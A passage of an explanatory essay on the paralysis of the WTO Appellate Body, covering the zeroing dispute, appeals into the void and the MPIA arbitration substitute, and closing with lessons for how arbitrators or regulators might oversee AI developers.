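| The Appellate Body reviewed the meaning of domestic laws | Nobody can judge whether a law breaks a treaty without working out what the law does |
| It treated its own reports as precedent | Governments and traders need similar cases to end in similar ways |

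The United States is partly to blame for the missed 90-day deadlines it complained about. Its complaint about precedent is more serious, and a dispute over how to calculate dumping explains why it cared so much. Suppose a foreign company sells a product at home for $100 and exports two units to the United States, one for $90 and one for $110. On average it has not dumped anything. American officials used a method called zeroing, which counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as nothing, producing a dumping margin of 5 percent.

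The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that the negotiators had never agreed to ban it, and that the WTO's anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading where the text permits more than one. In 2007 a panel sided with the United States. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in 2008 and said that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" to depart from them.

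Defenders of the ban point out that the same agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and ignoring the expensive sales hardly seems fair. Still, the United States had a real grievance. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, so nobody could correct the Appellate Body if it misread the treaty.

The remedy for that grievance was a way to overturn particular rulings, but the American veto stopped all appeals, including those unrelated to zeroing. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles that would have restated the 90-day limit and declared that reports were not binding precedent. The United States rejected them, arguing that the existing text already contained these limits and that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had disregarded it. The United States has since identified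 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

No one had to vote to abolish the Appellate Body. A body whose members serve fixed terms empties if one government blocks replacements for long enough, which in this case took about two and a half years. Governments can do the same to their own agencies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed US federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because its seats stayed empty, and nearly 3,800 cases piled up. Even before a body is empty, an appeals judge who wants a second term and has seen a colleague lose one over rulings has a reason to avoid offending a powerful government. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

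### Appeals into the void

WTO panels still hear disputes, and the losing side may still appeal. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government can now block a ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

Counts of these appeals differ. The trade-law scholar Kawase found 32 disputes on hold at the end of February 2025. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the director of the WTO's legal division counted 25 appeals into the void, including four in the past year. Kawase's figure probably includes appeals that were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work.

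The United States has taken advantage of the Appellate Body's vacancies. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that American tax credits favouring domestic content broke three WTO agreements (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026), and the United States appealed. On 24 February it also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the seats (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By the WTO meeting of 24 November the count had reached 102, and 132 members supported the proposal (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). At that meeting Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. It will get one if it asks again, but if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case.

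The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. Members brought 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year, compared with roughly 24 a year before the paralysis. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that in the two years to March 2026, members adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves. A losing government that can escape the ruling may settle on better terms for itself than one that cannot, so the number of settlements is weak evidence of whether complainants got what the rules promised them.

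Some governments have prepared to impose sanctions without WTO authorization and without a WTO arbitrator first checking the amount. The EU in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 changed their laws to allow this against a country that loses before a panel and then appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

Talks on repairing the system have made little progress. Members missed their own 2024 deadline, and a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would eliminate all appeals, including appeals into the void. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

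### The substitute

The WTO's rules have always let two members agree to arbitrate a dispute. In April 2020, a group that included the EU, China, Brazil and Canada used that rule to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its founding text, the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), sets up a pool of ten arbitrators, chosen by consensus among the participants and unaffiliated with any government. Three of them hear each appeal.

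A random draw under a rotation system selects the three arbitrators, so neither side has one who might favour the party that appointed them. The arbitrators have 90 days to decide, which they can extend only with the parties' agreement, and may address only issues necessary to resolve the dispute. Both limits respond to American complaints. The award is final, and no other member can block it.

Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 of the WTO's 166 members and 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of the 62 but act together in trade disputes, so the arrangement effectively has 35 separate participants.

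| | GATT before 1995 | WTO, 1995 to 2019 | WTO since December 2019 | Disputes between MPIA participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the accused government prevent a panel? | Yes, until 1989 | No | No | No |
| Can the loser block the ruling? | Yes, by withholding consensus | No | Yes, by appealing | No |
| Who hears an appeal? | Nobody | Three of seven permanent members | Nobody | Three arbitrators from a pool of ten |

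The arrangement is weaker than it looks in the last column because it is a political declaration. The two sides must still sign an arbitration agreement in each dispute, within 60 days of the panel's creation. A participant that refused would break its word and embarrass itself, but its opponent could not make it sign. Participants may also withdraw, although an agreement already signed for a dispute stays in force.

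Arbitrators had decided two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026. In December 2022 they ruled largely for the EU over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025 they reversed parts of a panel's decision in an EU case against China over intellectual property. In 2022 the EU and Türkiye, which is not a participant, separately agreed to arbitrate an appeal about medicines.

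The MPIA has had only two cases in six years, but Okonjo-Iweala argues that its main benefit is that participants do not appeal into the void against one another. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* summarises research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. The MPIA may not have caused this, because the governments that join are probably the ones that already wanted to follow the rules.

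The United States has not joined the substitute for the Appellate Body because it thinks the arrangement repeats that body's overreach. India objects that a club of willing members undermines the WTO's principle of consensus, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. The arrangement therefore cannot be used in a dispute with either country unless that country agrees, and a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

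Indonesia's dealings with the EU show that this may change when a country is winning its case. After losing a case over its restrictions on raw materials such as nickel ore, Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. The EU had repeatedly offered it arbitration, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). Indonesia then won a case over European restrictions on palm oil and in March 2026 asked to retaliate by between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a year, as World Trade Scanner reports. The EU strongly objected to the figure. By June the two had agreed on a procedure for the palm oil dispute that includes appeal arbitration if needed, and the EU said the arbitration over sanctions would have to be suspended, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. No such agreement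 covered the raw materials case.

### Precedent outlives the judges

IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, an analysis from a Canadian think tank, finds that panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's old reports, and suggests that this may explain why governments still bring cases. Panellists who serve for one dispute have good reasons to follow the reports, which are detailed, public and cited by both sides. A panel that ignores them has to work out its own answer.

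This continuity preserves the rulings that the United States considers mistakes as well as the useful ones. The arbitrators in the frozen fries case did take a different approach to how much panels should defer to national anti-dumping authorities, an issue central to the zeroing dispute. But Colombia had not challenged the panel's findings on that issue, and Alan Yanovich, a lawyer at Akin Gump, asked whether the arbitrators had needed to discuss it. Washington might like the new approach, but its complaint about unnecessary opinions could apply here too.

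Ad hoc arbitrators judging AI developers would face the same pressure to follow earlier decisions if those decisions were public. The first ruling on what counts as an adequate safety test would probably shape later rulings, whether or not the contract made it a precedent. It would be wise to decide beforehand who can overrule it.

### Where companies differ from states

No court can order the United States to fill the Appellate Body's seats or seize the assets of a government that ignores a trade ruling, but a court can seize the assets of an AI developer that loses an arbitration. The MPIA also binds only the governments that agreed to join it, whereas a national legislature can impose an enforcer on companies in its country without their consent.

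WTO remedies would also work poorly for companies. They generally don't cover past harm, so a government can keep an illegal tariff until its deadline for compliance and owe nothing for the years before. Under such a rule, a developer that released a dangerous model and later withdrew it would owe nothing, whereas an ordinary court can award damages for past harm. Developers also can't safely retaliate in proportion, as WTO members may, because skipping a safety test in response to a rival's skipped test adds to the danger.

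An AI regulator would share the Appellate Body's vulnerability to blocked appointments. A developer has no veto over a regulator's members, but it can lobby a president or a few senators to leave seats empty. A statute could let members serve until their successors take office, or let an outside official fill a seat that has been vacant for six months. Letting members stay on would have kept the Appellate Body running past December 2019. It would also have kept in office the judges whom the United States accused of overreach, so such a rule also needs a working way to correct rulings.

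The comparison with states is close again when developers are based in different countries. The United States and China cannot send inspectors into each other's companies, so an authority over developers in both countries would depend on an agreement between the two governments, and either government could later refuse to appoint the authority's judges.
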